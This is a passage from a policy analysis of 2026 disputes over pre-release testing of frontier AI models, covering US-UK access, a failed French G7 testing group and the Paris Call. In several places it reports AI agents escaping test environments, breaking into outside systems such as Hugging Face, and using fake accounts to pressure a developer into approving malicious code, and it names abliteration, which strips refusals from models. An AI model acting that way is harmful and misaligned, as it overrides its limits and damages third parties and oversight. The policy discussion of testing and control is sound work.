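The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and it wanted to go first because "they're American companies". The official called going first "our policy with every new frontier model".

The claim about policy is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. According to Anthropic, the American government and UK AISI both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Nothing in Anthropic's statement suggests that the British had to wait for the Americans. Bloomberg accordingly described the September request as a change of policy. Washington may always have looked at new models before the British did, and only in September asked companies to enforce that sequence.

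The two reasons also lead to different rules. If the aim is to secure American systems, Britain can have a model once those systems are secure, and a model with little hacking skill need not be held back. If the reason is the companies' nationality, the American government gets their models first, even those that pose no danger. Under a literal reading of the second rule, a model that Google DeepMind built in London would go to Washington before the British government could test it.

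### The reversal reported in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. The newspaper credited the change to lobbying by Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

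The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. Politico had two sources for the request, and a British official then confirmed its story to another news organisation. In October, other outlets mainly repeated the Telegraph's report of the reversal. Reuters asked representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment but got no immediate response, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal would fit a somewhat softer line in Washington, where Trump's new AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

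Permission to share models also does not guarantee that testers receive them. Neither Reuters nor LBC named a model that the British testers had received as a result, and it is unclear whether they ever got Mythos 5.1. The best hint comes from a weak source. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), published on 25 October, reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. This suggests that the institute had examined some newer Anthropic models, but it could have done so after their release.

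### What going first protects

A good argument for letting one government test a new model first is that nobody knows how dangerous the model is to share until somebody has tested it. The developer's home government is a natural choice because it has legal authority over the company and will get much of the blame if the model does harm.

A head start is particularly useful with models that find unknown flaws in software. Suppose a new model discovers a weakness in a program that American power companies use. During the exclusive period, testers can report it to the manufacturer, which can write a patch for the power companies to install. Meanwhile, anyone who wants to exploit the weakness has to find it without the model's help. The United States could want this protection even if it trusted Britain, since each additional tester adds a risk of a leak.

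Tests can also go wrong. During a British evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum. An American official could reasonably ask whether a model should go to a foreign laboratory before anybody knows how it behaves. But American companies have had similar accidents. Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, and in June an OpenAI agent gained access to files on an Australian government health portal. These accidents are a reason to make test environments safer everywhere, but they do not show that British tests are riskier than American ones.

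Delaying British testers' access by a few weeks gives American systems only limited protection. The American review process covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Attackers can use open models without permission, and Chinese laboratories release models without waiting for American approval. The delay therefore protects only against dangers that come from the newest closed American models and would reach attackers through Britain, which are a fairly small part of the problem.

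For the delay to improve safety, the review also has to find problems during the exclusive period. CAISI had only a few dozen technical staff in September and a growing number of models to evaluate, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's account of a Politico report. Intelligence agencies that join its tests may bring skills it lacks, but a model could still spend most of the exclusive period waiting to be tested.

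A set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 from 1 September, while the British government's testers could not. This makes sense if the purpose was to let Americans repair their systems first, but the repairs are never finished, because large organisations always have old software that they have not fixed. An official who wants American systems to be secure before sharing a model can therefore nearly always find a reason to wait longer.

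### What it costs allies

Without early access to new models, Britain first of all loses time to prepare for attacks. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so the flaws that a new model finds in the United States usually exist in Britain too. When a manufacturer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to identify the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it. American organisations that had the model early will have had time to prepare, but British ones will learn of the flaw only when everybody else does.

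UK AISI also loses some of its authority, because its influence depends on knowing things about new models that other governments do not. Politico described the institute's access as central to both Britain's response to AI risks and its plan to lead work on a global agreement. Burnham was offering the institute's services to the world the same week the public learned that Washington could tell companies to keep models from it.

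RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so the request comes at a bad time for testers everywhere. Missing one model also makes it harder to judge the next. Without results for Mythos 5.1, for example, the British testers could not tell whether a change in Anthropic's following model was sudden or part of a trend.

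Keeping new models from British testers would also harm the United States, because the testers find weaknesses in American companies' models. If they receive a model only after American organisations have begun to use it, the company that made it learns of some of the model's weaknesses later than it could have.

The June dispute shows what a trusted second tester might contribute. The American government relied on a report from Amazon, which has its own commercial interests, and Anthropic responded with its own tests. UK AISI already knew Fable 5's safeguards and might have been able to tell fairly quickly which side was right, but there is no sign that Washington asked it. CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but by then the models had been offline for days or weeks.

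Allies may conclude more broadly that they cannot rely on access to American models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment published two days after the June controls ended, called the American approach volatile and said that it undercut global safety and governance. The September request and its reported reversal within weeks gave allies more reason to agree. A government that can lose access at short notice will hesitate to build a testing programme around American models, even if it has access most of the time.

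### Testing in sequence

On paper, the September request put American tests first and British tests later, rather than excluding Britain permanently. As far as is known, it set no date for the British tests to begin. A fixed date would let the United States keep a head start and still give Britain time to test before release.

The 30-day period in the executive order of 2 June could be split, with the Americans testing alone for the first two weeks and the British joining them for the rest. Since the British published findings on the first Mythos model within six days, two weeks should be enough for at least a first assessment. If the American testers found a flaw that endangered, say, the power grid, they could ask for more time, but they would have to give a reason and a new date.

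Under such a timetable, the British findings would arrive close to the release, too late for some fixes, and the model might change between the two tests. In June Anthropic trained and added a new filter in less than three weeks. If it did the same between the American and British tests, the two teams would be testing different safeguards. Each would need to record exactly which version it had tested, as the Network's testers had to record their software settings.

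A company could avoid part of the delay by giving the two governments different versions of a model at the same time. British testers could start with the version that has all its safeguards, which is less useful for attacks, and look for ways around those safeguards. American testers would meanwhile examine what the model can do without safeguards, and Britain would get that version later. This could work for models like Fable 5, but it would not solve the problem for the Mythos models, which Anthropic supplies with relaxed safeguards because their users need help with serious security work.

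Rasser proposes a more ambitious solution. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models under published rules, and the United States and its allies to work towards recognising each other's reviews. If Britain accepted an American review, it would not need to repeat every test, and the Americans could rely on British work in return. But each government would have to trust how the other tests. Britain can hardly recognise an American process it has not seen, and in August it was still unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details.

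A sequence with a deadline could begin sooner, because it needs only an agreement between the two governments and the companies' consent. It could also be part of a wider arrangement such as the G7 scheme for "trusted partners". The main obstacle is that Washington would have to give up the option of waiting longer. Companies complied with its wishes in September without a legal order, partly because they did not want to anger the White House, so American officials could keep that option without losing much. If the Telegraph is right, they have stopped using it against Britain for now, but no published rule stops them from making the same request when the next model is ready.

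## The French proposal for a G7 testing group

The reversal that the Telegraph reported in October helped only Britain. France wanted an arrangement for the whole Group of Seven (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada), with the European Union also taking part. The G7 has no permanent staff. One member chairs it each year and sets the agenda, and joint texts need everybody's agreement. France held the chair in 2026 and the United States was due to take over for 2027, so French ministers had until the end of December to start a testing group.

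### Paris and Evian

The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026. In their declaration (G7 2026), they recognised that "malicious actors" could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They promised only to "initiate discussions" with members of the International Network, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and others, to make "AI risk assessment frameworks" easier to understand and compare. Such a framework sets out which dangers a company or government looks for and which results it considers too dangerous. Comparing frameworks is a way of sharing methods, the lowest of the four levels of cooperation.

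By the time the leaders met at Evian on 15–17 June, the American export controls had taken Anthropic's newest models offline. On the second day of the summit, *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) argued that two shocks had made the leaders rethink their interests: Mythos, which exposed the weakness of their computer defences, and then the American ban. Kirton thought the AI executives joining the leaders for the last session could tell Trump that the United States needed its G7 friends' help to keep its own networks secure. He added that the companies would prefer one common approach to eight sets of national rules.

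Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called it a "good thing" that American officials now saw frontier models as dangerous, but described the ban as a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). He wanted the G7 countries' security agencies to start working together, and he promised more money for the French AI industry in case they did not. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to American self-interest. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes her pointing out that European and American financial systems are interconnected. If European banks can't use the best models to find their weak spots, American banks are exposed too.

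At the end of the summit, Macron announced a plan for "a platform for discussion and cooperation between a number of democracies" (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). The members would set common standards and share what they learned about cybersecurity threats and how to deal with them. He said the leaders had agreed on this and their ministers would finalise it in September. He did not mention joint tests, and "a number of democracies" left open whether the platform was for the G7 alone.

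### "Trusted partners"

The leaders also discussed a quicker way to soften the American ban, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected foreigners access to advanced American models. The first report of the scheme, The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, relied on unnamed sources. The partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, a Reuters report. Macron expected progress within weeks. His main argument was that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment.

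Such a scheme would let partners use a model, which is different from letting them test it. A French bank on the list could search its own software for flaws, but it would not necessarily get a version with weaker safeguards or be free to share what it noticed about the model's behaviour. It also matters whether the partners are companies or countries. A list of companies could include the bank but leave out the French government's testers. If the partners are countries, someone has to check that each user belongs to a trusted one, and in June Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality.

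Little seems to have come of the scheme. Macron did not mention it in his closing statement. A month later, Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, still called it a "reported" initiative and described it as a US-led coalition. Over the summer, American officials vetted users of the most restricted models case by case, and on 1 September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. This vetting may have been the scheme in practice. If so, the US government alone chose the partners, and no rule entitled any ally to access.

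### Whether the leaders issued a statement on AI

Reports differ on what the leaders put in writing. Japan Today refers to a joint statement in which the leaders gave officials tasks on frontier AI. Macron listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects from Ebola to critical minerals, but none has AI in its title.

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) is mostly about trade and energy, but one paragraph deals with frontier models. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including those for the financial sector. They asked the G7's cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing", though only "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more within "existing G7 groups". The leaders did not mention testing or Macron's platform.

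Bitter credits the leaders with more. He writes that they also agreed unanimously to share data and to have "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and "algorithmic systems". This would have been close to what France wanted. But the growth statement contains no such line, and Bitter does not name the document he quotes. The line may come from the leaders' statement on protecting children online, since "algorithmic systems" is a common phrase in debates about social media. This is a guess, but it would fit with *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026), which counts 182 commitments in the nine documents and, in its summary of the summit's achievements on technology, mentions only the protection of children and young people.

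The agreement on a platform therefore rested on Macron's word. Trump may have agreed to it over lunch, but he had signed nothing that committed the United States to common standards, and French ministers had no text to cite to American officials in the autumn.

### What France asked for in the autumn

Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for digital affairs, held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, and asked the other governments to commit to a high-level group. The group would test advanced AI models and share information on their risks and on incidents, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays an article by Politico Europe. This was more ambitious than the plan Macron had described in June, which did not include testing.

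Diplomats usually use "high-level group" to mean a committee of senior officials, who do not test AI models themselves. If the French used the term in this sense, national institutes would presumably have run the tests, while the group decided which models to examine and shared the results. That would have been cooperation on the third level, close to a joint facility even though the group had no laboratory of its own.

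Germany and Italy, neither of which belongs to the International Network, would probably have gained the most. Britain would have gained less, since it already received most models directly from the companies, but a G7 agreement might have made it harder for Washington to interrupt that access again. The benefits for the United States were less obvious. It had priority access to almost all the models that the group would have wanted to test, and the other members could mainly offer it the skill of the British testers and news of incidents abroad.

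An exchange of information about incidents would have been useful to all seven countries. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers worldwide share models. The first government to hear of such an incident could tell the others which systems the agents attacked and how, so that they could check their own networks for traces. Otherwise they have to wait until a company publishes something. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in within days, but it did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's.

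### A summary in France's name

The ministers met online on 20 October. All seven countries, including the United States, took part, along with the EU and the OECD. The meeting produced a chair's statement, which the country holding the presidency issues on its own responsibility. It reports the discussion, and participants do not have to approve its wording or act on it.

*G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), by the editor of a Japanese news site, gives the most detailed account of the chair's statement and is based on the Japanese government's provisional translation. The French stated some needs quite firmly, for instance the need for a coordinated approach to understanding risks and sharing information about incidents. They also recorded that the ministers had discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. They were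 much more careful about the high-level group, writing that members had been "able to consider" several ways to improve coordination, including a dedicated group.

The group's purpose had changed too. Le Hénanff had described a group that would test models and exchange information, but in the chair's statement its role was to help the existing parts of the G7 coordinate, for example when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affected several of them at once. The French may have weakened the proposal to try to get American consent, or they may have recorded only the part that no one openly opposed.

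A comparison with the other G7 texts of 2026 shows how little the United States had accepted:

| Date | Text | Whose text it was | What it contained on AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | Digital ministers' declaration | All members | Discussions on comparing risk assessment frameworks |
| 17 June | Leaders' statement on growth | All members | Tasks for finance officials and the cyber expert group |
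| 20 October | Chair's statement | France | A high-level group as one option |
| 11 November | Foreign ministers' declaration | All members | AI named among several priorities |

The text in the last row came after the refusal. The US State Department joined the other G7 foreign ministries in a common text that named AI among its priorities, published the day after their meeting in Paris, according to Notizie.it's *G7 Esteri a Parigi*. So Washington was still signing G7 texts and did not object to every mention of AI in them.

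An American commitment to the testing group would have been worth having, because the United States would probably have done at least part of what it promised. Kirton reports that the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which scores how far members carry out what they sign, gave the United States 84% for the digital commitments of the 2025 summit, against an average of 91%.

### Two accounts of the failure

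Le Hénanff explained the failure to the French Senate on 4 November. She said the United States had chosen its own approach, was not prepared "at this stage" to issue a joint statement with the other six countries, and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. She regretted this and said France would carry on with its European partners. To Pontiki (2026), a Greek newspaper that also relays Politico's article, gives the fullest version of her remarks.

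An anonymous White House official gave Politico a different explanation, saying France had proposed a body that lacked clearly defined responsibilities and would have created unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force as the American way of bringing government and industry together.

Neither side denied what the other said. Le Hénanff described what the Americans had asked the others to do, and the official described what the Americans disliked about the proposal. The difference matters because France could bring back the same proposal later if Washington only needed time, but needed a new draft if Washington objected to the design.

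### Was the mandate vague?

The official made a fair point about testing. Within about four months, public descriptions of the French proposal changed from a platform for common standards to a group that tests models, and then to a group that coordinates other groups. None of these descriptions specifies whose models the group would examine, whether testers would get versions with weaker safeguards, or which officials could read the results. A government that had just asked companies to keep new models from British testers was unlikely to agree to joint testing without knowing these details.

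But negotiators often start from a vague mandate and make it clearer. The G7 countries could have agreed to set up the group and given officials three months to write its terms. Neither account of the talks mentions an American counter-proposal. Trump had also accepted a very vague commitment in June, to "enhance information sharing" "as appropriate."

The second half of the proposal, the exchange on incidents, would have been fairly easy to define. The governments would have needed a list of the kinds of incident to report, a contact in each country, a time limit, and a rule on who may see the reports. The US government had already told American developers to report security incidents, so it only had to decide how much of that information to pass on.

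The main obstacle seems to have been the commitment itself rather than the proposal's vagueness. If vagueness had been the problem, the United States would probably have accepted the exchange and asked for more work on the testing, but it seems to have done neither. However, the talks were confidential, and American negotiators may have offered more than either side has told the press.

### Would it have been unnecessary bureaucracy?

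The G7 already had four groups dealing with parts of the subject, which 春夏冬 lists from a footnote to the chair's statement. One is the digital and technology working group, and another brings together the members' cybersecurity agencies. The cyber expert group consists of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors. In the Ise-Shima group, foreign ministries discuss cyber policy. An American official could reasonably argue that the G7 did not need a fifth group.

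The French could reply that the existence of four separate groups was the reason for creating the testing group. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in software that banks in several countries use, and a hostile state begins to exploit it. The financial supervisors know which banks are at risk, and the cybersecurity agencies know how the attack works. The foreign ministries have to decide how to respond to the state behind it, and the digital ministries may have the contact at the company that made the model. Nobody is responsible for combining what these groups know during the first few hours.

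A simpler answer to this problem is to let one of the existing groups take the lead in an emergency. This would need no new body and would fit the leaders' preference in June for existing groups. But it would give France only the coordination, because none of the four groups has its own testers, and an expert on bank supervision is not the right person to judge whether a model can help with a biological weapon.

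Japan, like the United States, had a reason to prefer existing arrangements. It started the Hiroshima AI Process when it chaired the G7 in 2023. Under the process's reporting framework, AI developers voluntarily report how well they follow an international code of conduct, and the OECD publishes their answers. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round in 2025 and 31 in the second, in October 2026. 春夏冬 points out that a new institution would have set off a contest over its design and leadership, while Japan can bring its own framework to any arrangement that uses existing work. The chair's statement listed the framework and the International Network among the work to build on.

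The framework is useful for comparing what companies claim to do, but it cannot replace testing, because a company can answer every question honestly without knowing that its model will give users instructions for producing anthrax.

### Could the others wait for the American assessment?

Le Hénanff's words, as Politico reported them, could mean that the Americans were testing particular models or that they were reviewing what kind of AI policy the United States wanted. She gave no date for the results.

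If Washington meant tests of models, most of the work would normally fall to CAISI, which by the autumn was short of money and staff, had no permanent head and was not regularly publishing research. CAISI could still have been testing models, since staff can do that without a permanent director and without publishing what they find. But the other six governments were supposed to wait for results, and because CAISI rarely published, they would have needed a promise that Washington would share its findings privately. Le Hénanff did not mention such a promise.

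Any results would also go out of date quickly, because an assessment of the models available in October is of little use for judging those that companies release the following spring.

A policy review is easier to defend as a reason for delay. When the ministers met on 20 October, Washington had been building its new system for only about three weeks. Few governments would commit to an international body before deciding which of their own agencies should sit on it. France might have asked for the same patience in Washington's position. But a request for delay is more convincing with a date attached, and the obvious dates fall after the French presidency ends.

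AI companies had made discoveries that raised questions about the security of cryptography, the methods that keep bank transfers and private messages secret. In December, the White House repeated its assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That may well be correct, but French banks rely on cryptography as much as American ones do, and French officials could not check the assessment unless Washington showed them the evidence.

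### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House accord

Trump began promoting the term "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in his speech to the United Nations in late September, and a week later he told federal agencies to adopt it. The Super Intelligence Force takes its name from this campaign. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The official who spoke to Politico said the force's purpose was faster innovation and the safe deployment of models.

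The Force can do some things that the French group could not, because it has the president's attention and deals directly with the companies that make most frontier models. A warning from Clayton is likely to reach a chief executive within the hour. But the Force is a purely American body, and the official did not describe any role for allies. Because an intelligence chief runs it, information about dangerous models may reach Britain and Canada, whose intelligence services work closely with the American ones. Japan, Germany, France and Italy do not have such close intelligence ties with the United States.

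The second American alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now owned by SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The companies promised to introduce internal controls, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for checking compliance. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

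The accord had few deadlines at first, but the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on several. According to CNA, each company is to form an internal team by 31 December, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

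The accord goes further than the French proposal in one respect. The July attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's tests, before any outside government had a finished model to examine. Better controls within the company might have prevented it, but a G7 testing group probably would not have. An auditor with regular access can also spend several months examining how a company works, while government testers usually see one model for a few weeks.

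The weak point is that the company chooses and pays its auditor, and can look for another when the contract ends. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under laws and professional standards that took decades to develop, and they can lose their licence. AI auditors have nothing comparable yet. Each company also writes its own internal standards, so six auditors could approve six quite different levels of safety. The published milestones do not require anyone to send the findings to an allied government, or even to CAISI.

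The French group and the American accord could have existed side by side, because the accord concerns how companies behave while they develop models, while the group would have told governments what the models can do and what had gone wrong. Washington could have offered its allies the auditors' main findings as a first contribution to the group. Instead, the White House official presented the accord as a reason not to join.

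### December

Le Hénanff proposed returning to the talks in December. She also wanted France to keep working on the subject in Europe with its own testing institute, INESIA, and the public research institute Inria. On 9 November, Macron gathered governments and seven companies behind the Paris Call, a voluntary text on AI security described in Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

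In the first days of December there was no public sign that the G7 talks had resumed. Macron spent much of that week on the industrial side of AI. He and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought together eight European companies, including Airbus, Siemens and Mistral, which promised to work on joint projects, according to Enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026). The American task force met its six companies the day after this was announced.

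The ministers could still have met later in the month, but France was running out of time. The first American milestones fall on the last day of its G7 presidency and the others a month later. If Washington wants to see how its accord works before deciding on a joint group, it will be chairing the G7 by then, and the group can return to the agenda only if the United States puts it there. American officials may not have intended this when they asked the others to wait.

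## Attempts to proceed without full American support

A G7 text needs every member's agreement, so Washington's refusal was enough to stop the French testing group. The sponsors of a declaration that is open for signature can publish it with whoever is willing to sign. Finland and Norway did this in September 2026, and France did it in November with AI companies among the signatories. Britain wants to bring the United States and China back in through the G20, which it chairs in 2027.

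### A call for an international institution

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in New York on 21 September, during the week of the UN General Assembly. The signatories want companies to introduce "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get evaluations they trust. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

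The signatories are 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the office of the President of the Republic of Finland in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Many news reports incorrectly refer to 22 states. There are fewer countries than leaders because two signatories are Finnish and another is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

A capability threshold would presumably be a result on an agreed test, such as completing a long attack on a corporate network without human help. Somebody would have to run that test on every important new model and tell the institution when one passed, and the institution would then convene the member states. If the testers got a model only on the day it went on sale, the states would meet after customers already had it. The institution would therefore depend on early access to American models as much as the French group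 would have. The leaders did not say how it would get this access. As the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, they created no agency, defined no thresholds and bound nobody to a testing regime.

The phrase "enable verification" also leaves room for a modest institution that writes test methods and accredits testers, while national institutes do the testing. Støre seems to have wanted something stronger. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), he compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs its own inspectors. Stubb told Politico that he would also prefer such a body within the UN. But he wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject it merely for its UN connection, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru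 menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian summary of the interview. He was probably thinking of Trump, who distrusts the UN.

Mandatory testing is the call's boldest demand and the hardest to put into practice. Only a government with power over a company can make testing mandatory, and neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories can impose conditions on models sold in their own countries, but they cannot order an American company to show a model to anyone before it is finished.

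### Why Britain, France and Japan were missing

Five of the ten members of the International Network signed: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States did not. Singapore was the only signatory that had helped lead one of the Network's joint tests.

The British, French and Japanese governments do not seem to have explained their absence in public, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they did before and afterwards.

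Britain had refused to sign a similar text, the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A spokesman for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided some "harder questions" on national security, DW reported. Both complaints would also fit the September call. Burnham was to meet Trump the next day and wanted Britain to be an honest broker, so he may have been reluctant to sign a text that one of the main parties had stayed away from.

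France had planned its own meeting on AI for the same week. It held the presidency of the UN Security Council, which met at French request on 23 September and heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the meeting the first step of an "irreversible" effort at international regulation in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). French ministers were also still trying to get American consent to the G7 group, and signing a call for a UN institution might have made that harder. France is unlikely to have objected to the content, because seven weeks later it listed the call among the foundations of its own declaration.

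Japan's reasons are harder to guess. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed in November that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. A single institution setting standards for everyone does not fit well with that view, or with Japan's wish to build on its own Hiroshima process.

Rivalry among the middle powers probably did at least as much as fear of offending Washington to keep Britain, France and Japan from signing. Canada and Germany, which also belong to the G7, signed despite any such fear, as did Australia, one of the closest American allies. Britain, France and Japan each had a project of their own to lead. Their absence was a problem for the sponsors, because Støre hoped that the G7, which France chaired, and the G20, which Britain was about to chair, would take up the idea.

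### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call. Unlike the September call, it was signed by companies as well as governments, so it includes promises from the people who decide who may test a model.

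The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). On the points that matter most for joint testing, the participants promised the following:

| Subject | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, together with companies and researchers | Help to build the framework, and support tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
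| Public repository | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared repository | The same |
| Incident reporting | Work on early warning and on common categories of incident; offer whistleblowers a confidential channel | Work on early warning and on common categories of incident |
| Shutting down models | No specific promise | Install mechanisms to stop models they control, including during training and internal use |

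The companies added a second qualification to their promise on evaluation, saying they will support outside tests "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already shows its models to CAISI and UK AISI can therefore keep the promise without changing anything. The promise gives French or Canadian testers no new right of access. If the US government asks to test models first, a company can also describe that as an existing arrangement.

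The repository could be more useful. It may include testing software, methods for attacking a model's safeguards and the results of stress tests, all in one format. A small country could look up how a model performed without running the test itself, and researchers could notice if two institutes got different scores, as happened with the mathematics test in the Network's pilot. But each participant apparently decides which findings are "non-sensitive". The results that matter for national security will mostly stay out, and a company could leave out an embarrassing result on the same grounds. The participants set no date for opening the repository and named nobody to run it, though they said the Network could help make results comparable.

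On incidents, the wording becomes weaker as it gets more specific. The participants first commit to information sharing and early warning, then "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents, and finally agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The French G7 proposal had included a standing exchange between governments, which even the governments willing to sign this text left as a question to study.

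The promise about shutdown mechanisms is more concrete, and it covers training and internal use, the stage at which the attack on Hugging Face began. But it covers only operations within the company's control, and nobody can switch off a copy of an open model that a user has downloaded. The developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, but they did not promise a particular remedy.

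### Who signed in Paris

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

The shorter list is more likely to be right. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, citing the French presidency's communiqué, lists eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting. Those eight and France are the nine countries on the Dutch list, so the Dutch government may have mistaken participants for signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published after the Dutch list, also counts six. Downing Street's confirmation that Burnham took part doesn't show that Britain signed. However, the declaration remained open to new signatures, so Britain or Japan may have signed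 later.

The wording varies too. The Canadian version refers to the urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that sentence. The governments may have published different drafts, but the discrepancy matters because it leaves unclear whether the agreed text includes verification.

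The ten companies on the Canadian list are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and Musk's xAI did not sign. So three of the five companies with CAISI testing agreements joined the Paris Call.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Five days earlier, Anne Le Hénanff had told the French Senate that Washington would not join the G7 group, and nothing public suggests that Bessent's presence was a first step towards signing. His presence does suggest that the administration wanted to know what American companies were agreeing to and did not object strongly enough to keep them away. Bessent was a natural person to send, since the G7 leaders had asked finance ministers to discuss AI risks and he had received Amazon's findings about Fable 5 in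 June.

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc, who also points out that there are no shared limits on risk. Such a limit could, for example, bar a company from releasing a model that gives usable help with a biological weapon until it has fixed the problem. Under the Paris Call, two companies could get the same alarming result, and one could release its model while the other held back, without either breaking a promise. Libnanews noted that the French communiqué also gave no timetable or penalties.

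This criticism is correct, though it is hard to see how Macron could have got the same signatures for a stricter text. The American companies were still waiting to see what their own government would require. He could probably have got the participants to promise to open the repository by a set date, such as the summer of 2027, without limiting what they may release.

### Burnham's pact

Burnham hopes to unite the G20 countries around common standards for AI in what he calls a pact. Enikos, a Greek news site that summarises a Politico analysis of the plan, reports that he set out four principles to members of Parliament:

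1. Humans should remain in control of AI.
2. Laboratories should be open about their new discoveries.
3. Somebody independent should verify how developers manage risks.
4. Countries should make the most of the technology's benefits.

Only the call for independent verification would require a joint facility or something like it. If a company hires the verifier, the principle adds little beyond the audits in the White House accord. If government institutes do the verification, they need access to the models, and the British would again have to ask Washington.

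Burnham and his team were still working on the principles the weekend before he presented them on a Monday. A large cyberattack had hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and one person told Politico that this convinced him the matter was serious. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs Parliament's cross-party group on AI, said the principles needed a great deal more work. A Labour member of Parliament said that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

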